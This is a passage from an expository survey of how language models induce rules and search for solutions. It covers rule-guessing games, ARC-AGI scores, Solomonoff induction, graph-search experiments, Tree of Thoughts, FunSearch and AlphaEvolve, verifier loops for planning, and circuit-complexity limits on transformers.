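Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were confirming, compared with 66–82% for the models without reasoning. The more a model relied on confirming tests, the fewer games it won (rank correlation −0.78). In a regression that allowed for differences between models, going from no confirming tests to only confirming tests multiplied the odds of winning by 0.016, which would lower an 80% chance of winning to about 6%. The copy that answered sometimes made mistakes, but these had no clear effect on the result.

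The games were designed to make disconfirming tests the most useful, and a check of each turn supports this. For almost every model, the current hypothesis was narrower than the rule in more than half of all turns. Still, nobody in this study forced a model to change its tests, so part of the correlation could come from stronger models doing everything better. Players could also correct themselves by making a final guess, because a wrong one didn't end the game.

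Bertolazzi and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a", in 92% of the games it lost. Most of the stronger models did this more often in games they lost than in games they won. But lost games run to the full 20 turns and won games stop early, so a model has more chances to propose such a rule in a game it loses.

The results of this study and the one by Jin and colleagues are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, two small reasoning models, did worse than every model without reasoning. Three of the four reasoning models in the game study were also fairly small. Long reasoning may not help induction when the underlying model is weak, but the results from 2026 don't support a general claim that it hurts.

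### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The best-known tests of induction are grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The model is then given a new first grid and has to produce the second, but it doesn't have to state the rule, so these puzzles test prediction.

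The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private evaluation tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the ARC Prize organisation's contest. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. People have therefore collectively solved 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but an average person would score lower.

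| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | ARC Prize |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |

The contest entry ran on a private set of tasks, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, scores rose from almost zero to above 90% in 14 months, so the low ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025 are no longer evidence that language models can't induce new rules.

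How strongly this rise indicates better induction depends partly on training. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on those. Loo and colleagues tested the effect of such training in a small experiment, tuning Gemma-7B to predict how people had labelled the "wudsy" objects. The tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects. It did equally well on 20 rules left out of the tuning, but those rules mostly recombined familiar parts. A model that had seen "circle or blue, but not both", for instance, might have to learn the same rule with "not blue" in place of "blue". Tuning made almost no difference on two other rules, which were based on whether a shape has the majority or minority colour, an idea missing from the training set.

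Something similar may be true of ARC-AGI-2. A model could learn common transformations in training, such as filling, reflecting and extending lines, and become very good at finding the combination that fits the examples. That would still be induction, because the model has to choose among many combinations from a few examples. But it would not show that the model can learn a rule built from unfamiliar parts. The scores can't distinguish between these two abilities, and companies publish little about the puzzles they train on.

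Cost also matters because a system with a large enough budget could score well with quite poor guesses, by generating a huge number of candidate rules and testing each one on the examples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, named after a newer test with interactive environments, therefore plots the cost per task next to the score. It also notes that gains typically level off as a model reasons for longer. The winning contest entry cost $0.20 per task. GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at "a negligible cost per ..." according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator's newsletter. These low costs make brute force an unlikely explanation for the recent scores. However, the cost per task excludes training, so a model that had practised on a great many puzzles would still look cheap.

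### Solomonoff induction

All of these tests depend on somebody choosing the rules. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general theory of prediction in 1964 that covers every rule a computer can follow. It treats each possible program as a hypothesis about the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define it for a sequence x as

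M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The probability that a comes next is then M(xa)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with a.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs produce it. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 9 bits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. If the next symbol is a 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the weight.

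This method learns quickly. Suppose an N-bit program produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always chooses the more probable symbol. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong symbol, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program has a weight of 2^(−N) and is never eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most N times, and the predictor makes at most N mistakes however long the sequence is. For random sequences, Solomonoff proved a similar limit on the total error in the predicted probabilities, as long as some program can compute the true probabilities.

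No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general procedure can identify which ones will. The theory is still influential as an ideal, and AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, uses it to make predictions.

### Comparing networks with the ideal

Language models also predict the next symbol from the earlier ones. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers, the type of network behind language models, approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions of Solomonoff induction, so researchers have to test such claims with substitutes.

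Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks on the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. In theory, a network trained on enough of this data would converge on a version of Solomonoff induction, but only if the network could represent that version and training could find it. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

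The benchmark was the length of the program that had produced each sequence, after removing instructions with no effect. The ideal predictor includes that program in its sum, so its total loss can't be greater than the program's length in bits. Its loss could be far smaller, because other programs may produce the same sequence. All the networks had a loss below this limit, and larger networks did better. That is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs. But the ideal predictor's loss may also be well below the limit, so the result doesn't show that the networks came close to it.

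In an easier case, where the probability of each symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols before it, transformers could be compared exactly with the best possible predictor. That predictor is an algorithm called context tree weighting, which averages over all the possible patterns of dependence, much as Solomonoff induction averages over programs. On sequences of 256 symbols, the training length, the largest transformer matched the algorithm almost perfectly. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers did badly, and another kind of network, the LSTM, did best. The transformers had evidently learned to imitate the averaging at the training length without learning a procedure that works at any length.

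Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on random programs could handle 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers improved slightly. The researchers say their results can't guarantee that the networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disagrees with Young and Witbrock. It includes a test with 11,250 simple mechanisms, each of which generates a string of 0s and 1s, and uses 48 of these mechanisms as targets. The test compares a predictor that weights the mechanisms by program length with several statistical methods and a small transformer. The design favours the program-based predictor, because every target comes from the set of mechanisms that it searches. The transformer was also small and trained only for this task, so its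 performance would be weak evidence about a large model with broad training.

### Whether training approximates it

There is a good argument that training pushes a network towards something like Solomonoff induction. Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the symbol that actually comes next. If each training sequence comes from one of many sources, the best possible predictor, as Grau-Moya and colleagues explain, is

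P(next | so far) = Σ P(source | so far) × P(next | so far, source)

This predictor works out which sources could have produced the text so far and averages their predictions. Solomonoff induction does the same with programs as the sources, but differs in how much weight it gives each source at the start. A network trained on human text should favour patterns that people often produce, which may not be those with the shortest programs. The argument therefore supports the claim that training approximates Bayesian prediction for the training data, but it supports the stronger claim about Solomonoff induction only for networks trained on random programs.

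Program length depends on the programming language, so a defender could reply that some language makes the patterns of human text short. A result from Grau-Moya and colleagues supports this reply. They prove that, under mild conditions, any computable way of choosing programs at random that gives every program some chance is equivalent to flipping coins in a different universal language. But if the language can be chosen after the fact, the claim rules out very little, because almost any pattern of preferences over a limited set of data would count as Solomonoff induction for some language.

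The remaining part of the claim is that transformers share the ideal predictor's breadth, meaning its ability to eventually learn any pattern that a program can produce. No experiment has shown this. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the proof of convergence covers only the ideal predictor, and that the two systems are not mathematically equivalent in general. The failure on longer sequences is evidence against this breadth, at least for small networks.

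The benchmark results on simplicity also seem relevant. In INABHYD, models often missed the simplest explanation. In the "wudsy" test, GPT-4 tended to describe the objects with long lists of features where a short rule would do. It never found a good rule for "one or the other, but not both", which is very short in most programming languages. But these results concern the rules that models state, while Solomonoff induction is a theory of prediction, and GPT-4 predicted much better than it explained on the "wudsy" test.

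Computing time is a firmer limit, because a program may need thousands of steps to produce its next symbol, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't generally simulate them in one forward pass. Networks sometimes find shortcuts, but not for every program. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest using larger networks or a chain of thought to get closer to the ideal.

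## Experiments on search, by the model and by a program around it

Researchers have tried three ways of arranging the search. A network can compare alternatives inside a single forward pass, a model can write its attempts and dead ends into its scratchpad, or a harness can run the search, storing the alternatives and calling the model only to extend or judge them. The model deserves less credit for the solution as the harness does more of the search.

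### Finding a path in one forward pass

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that received a graph, written as a list of one-way links between points, along with a starting point and a goal. They had one forward pass to name the next point on a path to the goal. Finding a proof from if-then statements is the same problem. For example, if mammals are warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals can shiver, the proof that mammals can shiver is a path with two links.

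The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because the network can find the right path by ruling out the others. Random graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two. A network trained on them did badly on graphs with a lookahead of five, although its training data included some such graphs.

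The researchers then built graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 points each, a six-layer network was nearly perfect on new graphs of every type in the study. When the training graphs stopped at a lookahead of 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

To recover the network's method, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. The network works on all the points at once. For each point, it stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. On the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, one layer might record that point 1 leads to 3 and that point 3 leads to 5. The next layer combines the two and adds 5 to point 1's set. The sets can therefore double in size at every layer. This method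 explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, and the researchers did not find it in an untrained one. It solves a search problem, but it is closer to a fixed procedure than to search in the usual sense because the network never selects or abandons a branch.

With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger, with the graphs fixed at 31 points, did not reliably reduce the training needed. The researchers also tried a written search. The network received the list of points visited so far in a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up, and had to name the next point. Three layers were enough for this task, but networks still struggled with larger graphs. Bigger networks learned the written task from fewer examples but used more computation in total.

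The researchers conclude that future transformers will not learn to search through standard training. That is a lot to infer from tiny networks trained only on graphs, and they acknowledge that much larger models or a gradual curriculum might do better.

### Training data that teach a shortcut

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of failure to the choice of training graphs. The networks received a table of the two-way links among 20 points and had to predict, for every pair, whether a path joins them. A two-layer network was almost perfect on new random graphs, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains and nearly every graph made of two separate clusters, each with all its points linked to one another.

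The network had partly learned to count links. In a random graph, two points that each have many links are probably connected by a path, so this shortcut usually works. It fails on the two clusters, where every point has many links but no path leads from one cluster to the other.

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with two layers can follow paths of up to nine steps. If many training graphs contain connected points further apart than that, the network can't get those pairs right by following links, so training rewards the shortcut. When they removed the graphs with longer paths, an ordinary two-layer transformer succeeded on the two chains. A few overlong paths did no harm. In a related test, training a one-layer network only on paths shorter than its limit also failed, because the network did not extend its method to longer ones.

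This probably doesn't explain the failures on larger graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Those networks had more layers than their longest paths required, so the difficulty was in learning the method.

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), each training example named two points in a graph and said whether a path led from the first to the second. The network was never shown the graph itself, and had to answer for pairs it had not seen. It did well when the points formed a grid with every link pointing right or up. For example, (2, 3) leads to (4, 5) but not to (4, 1), because a path can never reduce either coordinate. A network that has learned the coordinates can therefore answer by comparing them, without following a path.

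Larger networks did better on grids but only slightly better on 100 points divided into ten separate chains, where the network also has to learn which chain each point belongs to. Graphs with the same number of chains were easier when the chains were longer. The grid results are good evidence that a network can draw multi-step conclusions from facts scattered through its training data. They are only weak evidence that it searches, because a network with a good internal map doesn't need to.

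### A network that loops before it answers

Some experimental models reason without writing anything down. They do extra computation by passing their activations through the same layers many times before producing a token. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and a repeatable block of four layers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repeats, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

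Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a reversal as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three passes in a row and a different answer later leads for at least three and wins. This happened in 32% of cases.

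The model was right in 52% of the cases where it backtracked, and Cui and Ye report that its accuracy there was 34% higher than in the other cases. If that is a relative gain, accuracy was about 39% when the model did not backtrack. They say backtracking makes the model more accurate, but they only compared cases where it backtracked with cases where it did not. To test the claim, they would have to prevent backtracking and see whether accuracy fell.

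In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option that was closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so chance would be about 33%, which is still far below 72%. They also ran one intervention, replacing the plausible wrong options with silly ones. The model took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible. In the abstract, Cui and Ye describe this as 54% shorter exploration on the easy versions, but the reduction is about 35%.

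The results show that a network can switch its leading answer without writing any intermediate text, and that it takes longer on harder choices. It is less clear whether this is search. The prompt contained all four alternatives, so the model did not have to generate any, and a system that only added up evidence for each option would also sometimes switch its leading answer.

### Learning to search in writing

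Most text on which language models train shows finished solutions, without the failed attempts that came before them. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether failed attempts are useful training data. They used the game Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18, a clean solution has three lines:

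1. 74 + 24 = 98
2. 36 + 44 = 80
3. 98 − 80 = 18

A stream of search for the same puzzle is much longer. It lists five possible opening steps, starts with 74 − 44 = 30, and shows what could follow. It then covers the other four branches before returning to the first, which continues with 36 − 24 = 12 and then 30 − 12 = 18.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such texts with 12 simple search programs. Only 57% of the texts reached the target. They trained one network with 250 million parameters on these texts and an identical one on 500,000 clean solutions, for the same number of training steps. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51.27% of puzzles. The one trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, even though it had seen far more correct solutions.

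The first network also writes much more before it finishes, so it gets more computation and storage on every puzzle. Letting the network trained on clean solutions make many attempts would help separate the benefit of searching from that of extra computation. But the first network's written search was fairly accurate, with only 0.8% of its exploration steps invalid and about two arithmetic mistakes per puzzle. It did not closely copy any one of the 12 programs.

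Further training on the network's own successful searches added about five percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method added about six. After this, the networks solved about 36% of the training puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve while producing the data, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve. These results are limited evidence that the networks discovered a better search method, because the programs were deliberately weak and dropped most branches early. Gandhi and colleagues' branching formula gives 24 possible first steps, then 12, then 4, or 1,152 sequences in all. A program that tried every sequence would solve every puzzle that has a solution.

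### Whether reasoning models search or wander

In Stream of Search, the model learned a format designed for searching. Reasoning models get no such format, and Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that these models wander rather than explore systematically. Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if every step is allowed, it reaches a solution, and removing any step would lose a solution or a dead end.

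They found many violations in the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B alternated between two expressions 90 times and ran out of tokens. In other tasks, models skipped parts of the search, returned to the wrong branch after a dead end, or kept using information that an earlier step had made outdated.

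Lu and colleagues explain why such lapses might go unnoticed on small problems. Suppose that a problem is a tree in which every point has two branches, and that the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each level. With depth d and m solutions, its chance of finding at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q at 90%, the formula gives these chances:

| Depth of the tree | One solution | Ten solutions |
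|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 35% | 99% |
| 21 | 12% | 73% |
| 41 | 1.5% | 14% |

A model that overlooks one branch in ten would look almost perfect on a shallow problem with ten solutions and fail badly on a deep one. The arithmetic is the same as for errors in long puzzles. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real tree neighbouring solutions share branches, and a single lapse can lose several at once. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore probably too high.

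To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues had six models list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a smaller share of the orderings as their number grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. Listing every solution is an odd test of search, because most problems need only one and a good searcher ignores most of the tree. A model can also fail to finish a very long list correctly because errors accumulate or it runs out of space. The printed traces are better evidence of wandering than the coverage scores, but Lu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each fault is.

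Two studies from 2026 suggest that models can produce better reasoning than they usually do. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* describes random searches through the possible reasoning paths of five models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For every model and benchmark, some paths were both shorter and more accurate than the model's normal output, but they were rare, and rarer still in the larger models. The researchers take this difference between model sizes as a sign that larger models plan better on their own, but it could also mean that models with high scores have less room to improve.

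*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that when researchers widened the range of continuations explored during writing, reasoning models found short, precise chains with high confidence and stopped at a suitable point. Without this exploration, the same models reasoned much less efficiently. In both studies, the researchers' procedure supplied the extra exploration. The models could produce good paths but did not reliably find them when writing a single chain.

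### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, gave control of the search to a program. They tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard instances of the Game of 24, and the method worked like this:

1. The program shows GPT-4 the numbers that remain and requests possible next steps. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one option is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 rates the chance of reaching 24 from each new set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each set.
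3. The program keeps the five best sets and drops the rest.
4. After three such rounds, GPT-4 writes out the full equation for the best result.

GPT-4 proposes the steps and evaluates them. The program remembers the candidates and selects the ones to continue, using GPT-4's ratings.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
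| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per round | 45% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought, chosen with the correct result known | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per round | 74% |

GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with one attempt at each and 74% with tree search, which made dozens of calls per game. Part of the gain comes from trying more often, since GPT-4 solved 49% of the games at least once in 100 ordinary attempts. Tree search still did better, fairly clearly because it could drop a bad first step before building on it. About 60% of the chains of thought had made the game unsolvable with their first step.

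How well the model proposes steps seems to matter more than how well it judges them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), which used the same set of games, concludes that larger models are better at generating steps but not at telling good ones from bad.

The program can also prevent some of the faults that Lu and colleagues found in written reasoning. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that different texts may lead to the same position, and that classical search programs have long been able to detect such duplicates. A program that stores the positions it has visited won't try the same sum 90 times. Sharon adds that current tree-search systems make little use of these older techniques.

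### Cheaper judgements and trained trees

Rating every step takes extra calls to the model. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, avoid them by using the probability that the model gave a step when it wrote it. Their program uses an existing method called Levin tree search, which always continues from the position with the lowest value of

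cost = depth / probability

where the probability is that of the whole path so far. The number of positions that the program expands before it reaches an end point is at most the lowest cost among the end points in the tree. If an end point is four steps down a path and the model gives each step a probability of 70%, its cost is 4 / 0.7⁴, or about 17. At 30% per step, it is about 494. The search is therefore fast when the model already favours a path that leads to an end point, and slow when it doesn't.

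Levin tree search also avoids committing too early to one branch. If the left branch has a probability of 51% and the right 49%, a depth-first program may explore everything on the left before it tries the right. Levin tree search switches to the right once the paths on the left become less likely than the untried branch. Pendurkar and Sharon tested it with four models on Blocksworld, logic questions and sorting, and found that it matched or beat the search methods from Tree of Thoughts when the number of model calls was fixed. The guarantee covers only how soon the program reaches an end point, which may be a wrong answer.

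In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to write search trees. At each position, the model lists several next steps and marks each one as open, failed or finished. A program then copies every open branch into a separate context and calls the model again, so the model never reads the other branches. The program also stores the tree and sets the order in which branches are explored.

| Training and method | Game of 24 | Grid navigation, larger than in training |
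|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 17.0% | 33.0% |
| Whole search written as one long text | 47.0% | 81.1% |
| Whole search written as a tree, with branches kept apart | 100% | 91.5% |
| Tree of Thoughts, best of 100 results | 32.0% | 42.7% |

The two middle rows are the most informative, because both models learned from whole searches and differ mainly in whether abandoned branches stay in the text the model reads. Keeping them out more than doubled the score on the Game of 24, so these branches may cause a good part of the trouble with written search. The top row again shows the weakness of training on clean solutions. The tree model's advantage was much smaller on grade-school mathematics, where it solved 61.6% of problems and the model trained only on solutions solved 55.8%. Tree of Thoughts solved 62.3%, but it had 100 chances per problem.

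Kim and colleagues say that the model generates the whole tree in a single pass, but they also describe the program making separate calls for separate branches. The perfect score also comes from a small game with known rules, for which they could generate complete, correctly labelled trees to train on. Few real problems offer training data of that quality.

### Board games

Board games allow a direct comparison of search in text with search by a program, because the same model can be used for both. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, made this comparison in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, using a language model they trained on chess, Connect Four, Hex and a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions.

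In the external version, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search. It explores many possible continuations, spends more effort on moves that have turned out well so far, and then plays the move that looks best. The language model supplies the candidate moves and their values and works out the position after each move, so the search needs no game engine. In the internal version, the model writes a search tree as text and then picks a move. It does all the proposing, evaluating and selecting itself, and its scratchpad is the only memory.

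Both versions played substantially better than the model without search. The researchers report grandmaster-level chess with a search budget closer to a human player's than to a chess engine's. The base model evaluated positions unusually well because it had trained on a great deal of data about these games. A model that evaluated them poorly would gain less, because the search would use its computation on bad moves.

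### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The systems described so far look for answers that somebody already knows or could easily compute. FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, looks for new ones. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*. It searches for a computer program that produces a good solution, and repeats this cycle:

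1. The harness picks a few high-scoring programs from a database and puts them in the prompt.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The harness runs it, scores the result exactly, and throws away programs that fail.
4. The harness adds the working program to the database, which consists of several separate populations. From time to time it replaces the weakest populations with copies from the strongest, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

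One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions per dimension such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. The search took on the order of a million samples from the model, most of which were not useful.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, applies the same approach to whole programs and uses stronger models. One result was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Results got worse when the researchers removed the database and gave the model the same starting program every time, and also when they used only a small model. This suggests that the results depended on both the evolutionary loop and the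 model.

The systems divide the work as follows.

| System | Proposes | Evaluates | Remembers | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | Model | Model | Scratchpad | Model |
| Tree of Thoughts | Model | Model, in separate calls | Program | Program, by the model's ratings |
| Levin tree search | Model | Model, through its probabilities | Program | Program |
| TSLM | Model | Model, through learned marks | Program | Program |
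| Board games with Monte Carlo tree search | Model | Model | Program | Program |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Model | Program, by running the code | Database | Program |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the only systems in the table with an evaluator that doesn't depend on the model's own ratings. The rule-induction system of Parab and colleagues used an interpreter in much the same way. With an exact score, the search can succeed even if most of the model's proposals are wrong, because a bad program wastes only the time taken to run it. In Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, a mistaken rating can make the search discard the only branch that leads to a solution.

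### Proposing and verifying

Kambhampati thinks all planning with language models should work this way. He and his colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan on their own. They argue that models can't reliably check plans either, because checking also requires reasoning, so having a model criticise its own work doesn't solve the problem. In their view, though, models contain a lot of knowledge about the world and are good at suggesting plausible candidate plans.

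The proposed system puts the model in a loop with sound verifiers, programs that never accept an invalid plan. The model proposes a complete plan, the verifiers check it, and a surrounding program returns any errors to the model for another try. Every plan the system outputs is therefore valid, however unreliable the model is. But the loop can run forever if the model never proposes a valid plan.

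GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks when the validator VAL checked its plans and gave up to 15 rounds of feedback, compared with about a third in a single attempt. On Blocksworld with disguised names, it solved only about 10% with feedback. VAL checked plans equally well in both cases, but GPT-4 generated too few valid ones.

Newer evidence contradicts the claim that models cannot plan. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved roughly two-thirds of the tasks without tools or feedback, even when the names were random. Sharon still wrote in 2026, citing work from 2023 and 2024, that models fail to produce valid plans reliably even in simple domains. That is defensible only if it means that models can produce valid plans but do not do so consistently.

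The case for the verifier is much stronger. Gemini failed about a third of those tasks, and a user given all its plans would have needed VAL or a similar tool to tell which ones to trust. A better model needs fewer rounds of feedback, but its plans still aren't guaranteed to be correct.

Whether a model can learn to do the checking is less settled. In *TSLM*, the model marked partial solutions well enough to solve every Game of 24 in the test, which contradicts a general claim that models can't judge them. But it had learned to do this from correctly labelled trees for that one game. In *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 rated partial solutions without being trained to do so. Its ratings were useful but fallible, and a quarter of the games stayed unsolved.

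A sound verifier also needs an exact description of what counts as a solution. FunSearch has one, which is that no three points in a set may lie on a line. Yao and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts on creative writing, where the task was to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. A program can check the last sentence of each paragraph, but Yao and colleagues had to use GPT-4 ratings and human readers to judge coherence. Even for planning tasks, a validator can only check a plan against the formal description, which may be wrong.

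## What storage adds in theory

When small transformers searched graphs in a single forward pass, each layer could at most double the distance the network had covered, so a network with a fixed number of layers must fail once the paths are long enough. Theorists have proved more general results about which problems transformers can solve in one pass, and how many more they can solve if they write intermediate text and read it back. These theorems assume the best possible weights, which training may not find.

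### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody rearranges them n times. To work out where each cup ends up, a person would write down the new order after every rearrangement. A forward pass can't keep updating the order like this for long, because each layer processes all the tokens at once and can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with 40 layers has 40 sequential steps per forward pass, however long the input is.

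A faster method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 rearrangements to one in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list.

Theorists make this precise with circuits of logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, though their width may increase. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each part of each layer with a small circuit. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is also fixed.

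Nobody has proved that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits' depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but they can't even rule out that it equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Many claims about what a transformer cannot do in one pass therefore depend on unproved conjectures.

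The limit can also matter less in practice than it first appears. If each layer combined rearrangements in pairs, 30 layers would be enough for about a billion of them. The limit is more serious for problems with no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number whose prime factors are unknown. Each squaring seems to need the result of the one before.

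Li and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers in three conditions. Some learned to give only the final answer, and others to write out the intermediate results first. A third group received the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not write them down and read them back. The addition study by Nye and colleagues lacked this third condition, and its models with a scratchpad had also received more teaching.

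Networks that wrote nothing mostly scored about 20% on rearrangements of five objects, even with the extra targets, which is no better than guessing a number from one to five. Only the networks that wrote a chain did well. For repeated squaring, a single layer was enough with a chain, while networks without one had difficulty. But Li and colleagues divided by primes, which leaves a mathematical shortcut, so their version doesn't fully meet the conditions under which the problem is thought to need every step. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by seven is in TC⁰, and the extra targets alone worked well there on lists of moderate length. This pattern is good evidence that reading back written results made the difference, rather than the extra targets. But Li and colleagues designed the chains themselves, so the networks did not have to discover what to write down.

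A scratchpad adds forward passes as well as storage, and the theory helps to separate the two. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers prompted a model to write a row of dots before its answer, one for each token the problem needed. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots add forward passes, but because each dot is known in advance, no pass depends on the result of an earlier one. The extra passes therefore make the computation wider but not deeper. When a model writes down an intermediate result instead, the next pass can start from that result and apply all its layers to it.

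### How the class grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a scratchpad adds to what a transformer can compute, depending on the scratchpad's length. Earlier results covered particular problems. The paper cites Feng and colleagues, who had shown that a scratchpad lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one.

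Merrill and Sabharwal compare transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. Their main result is

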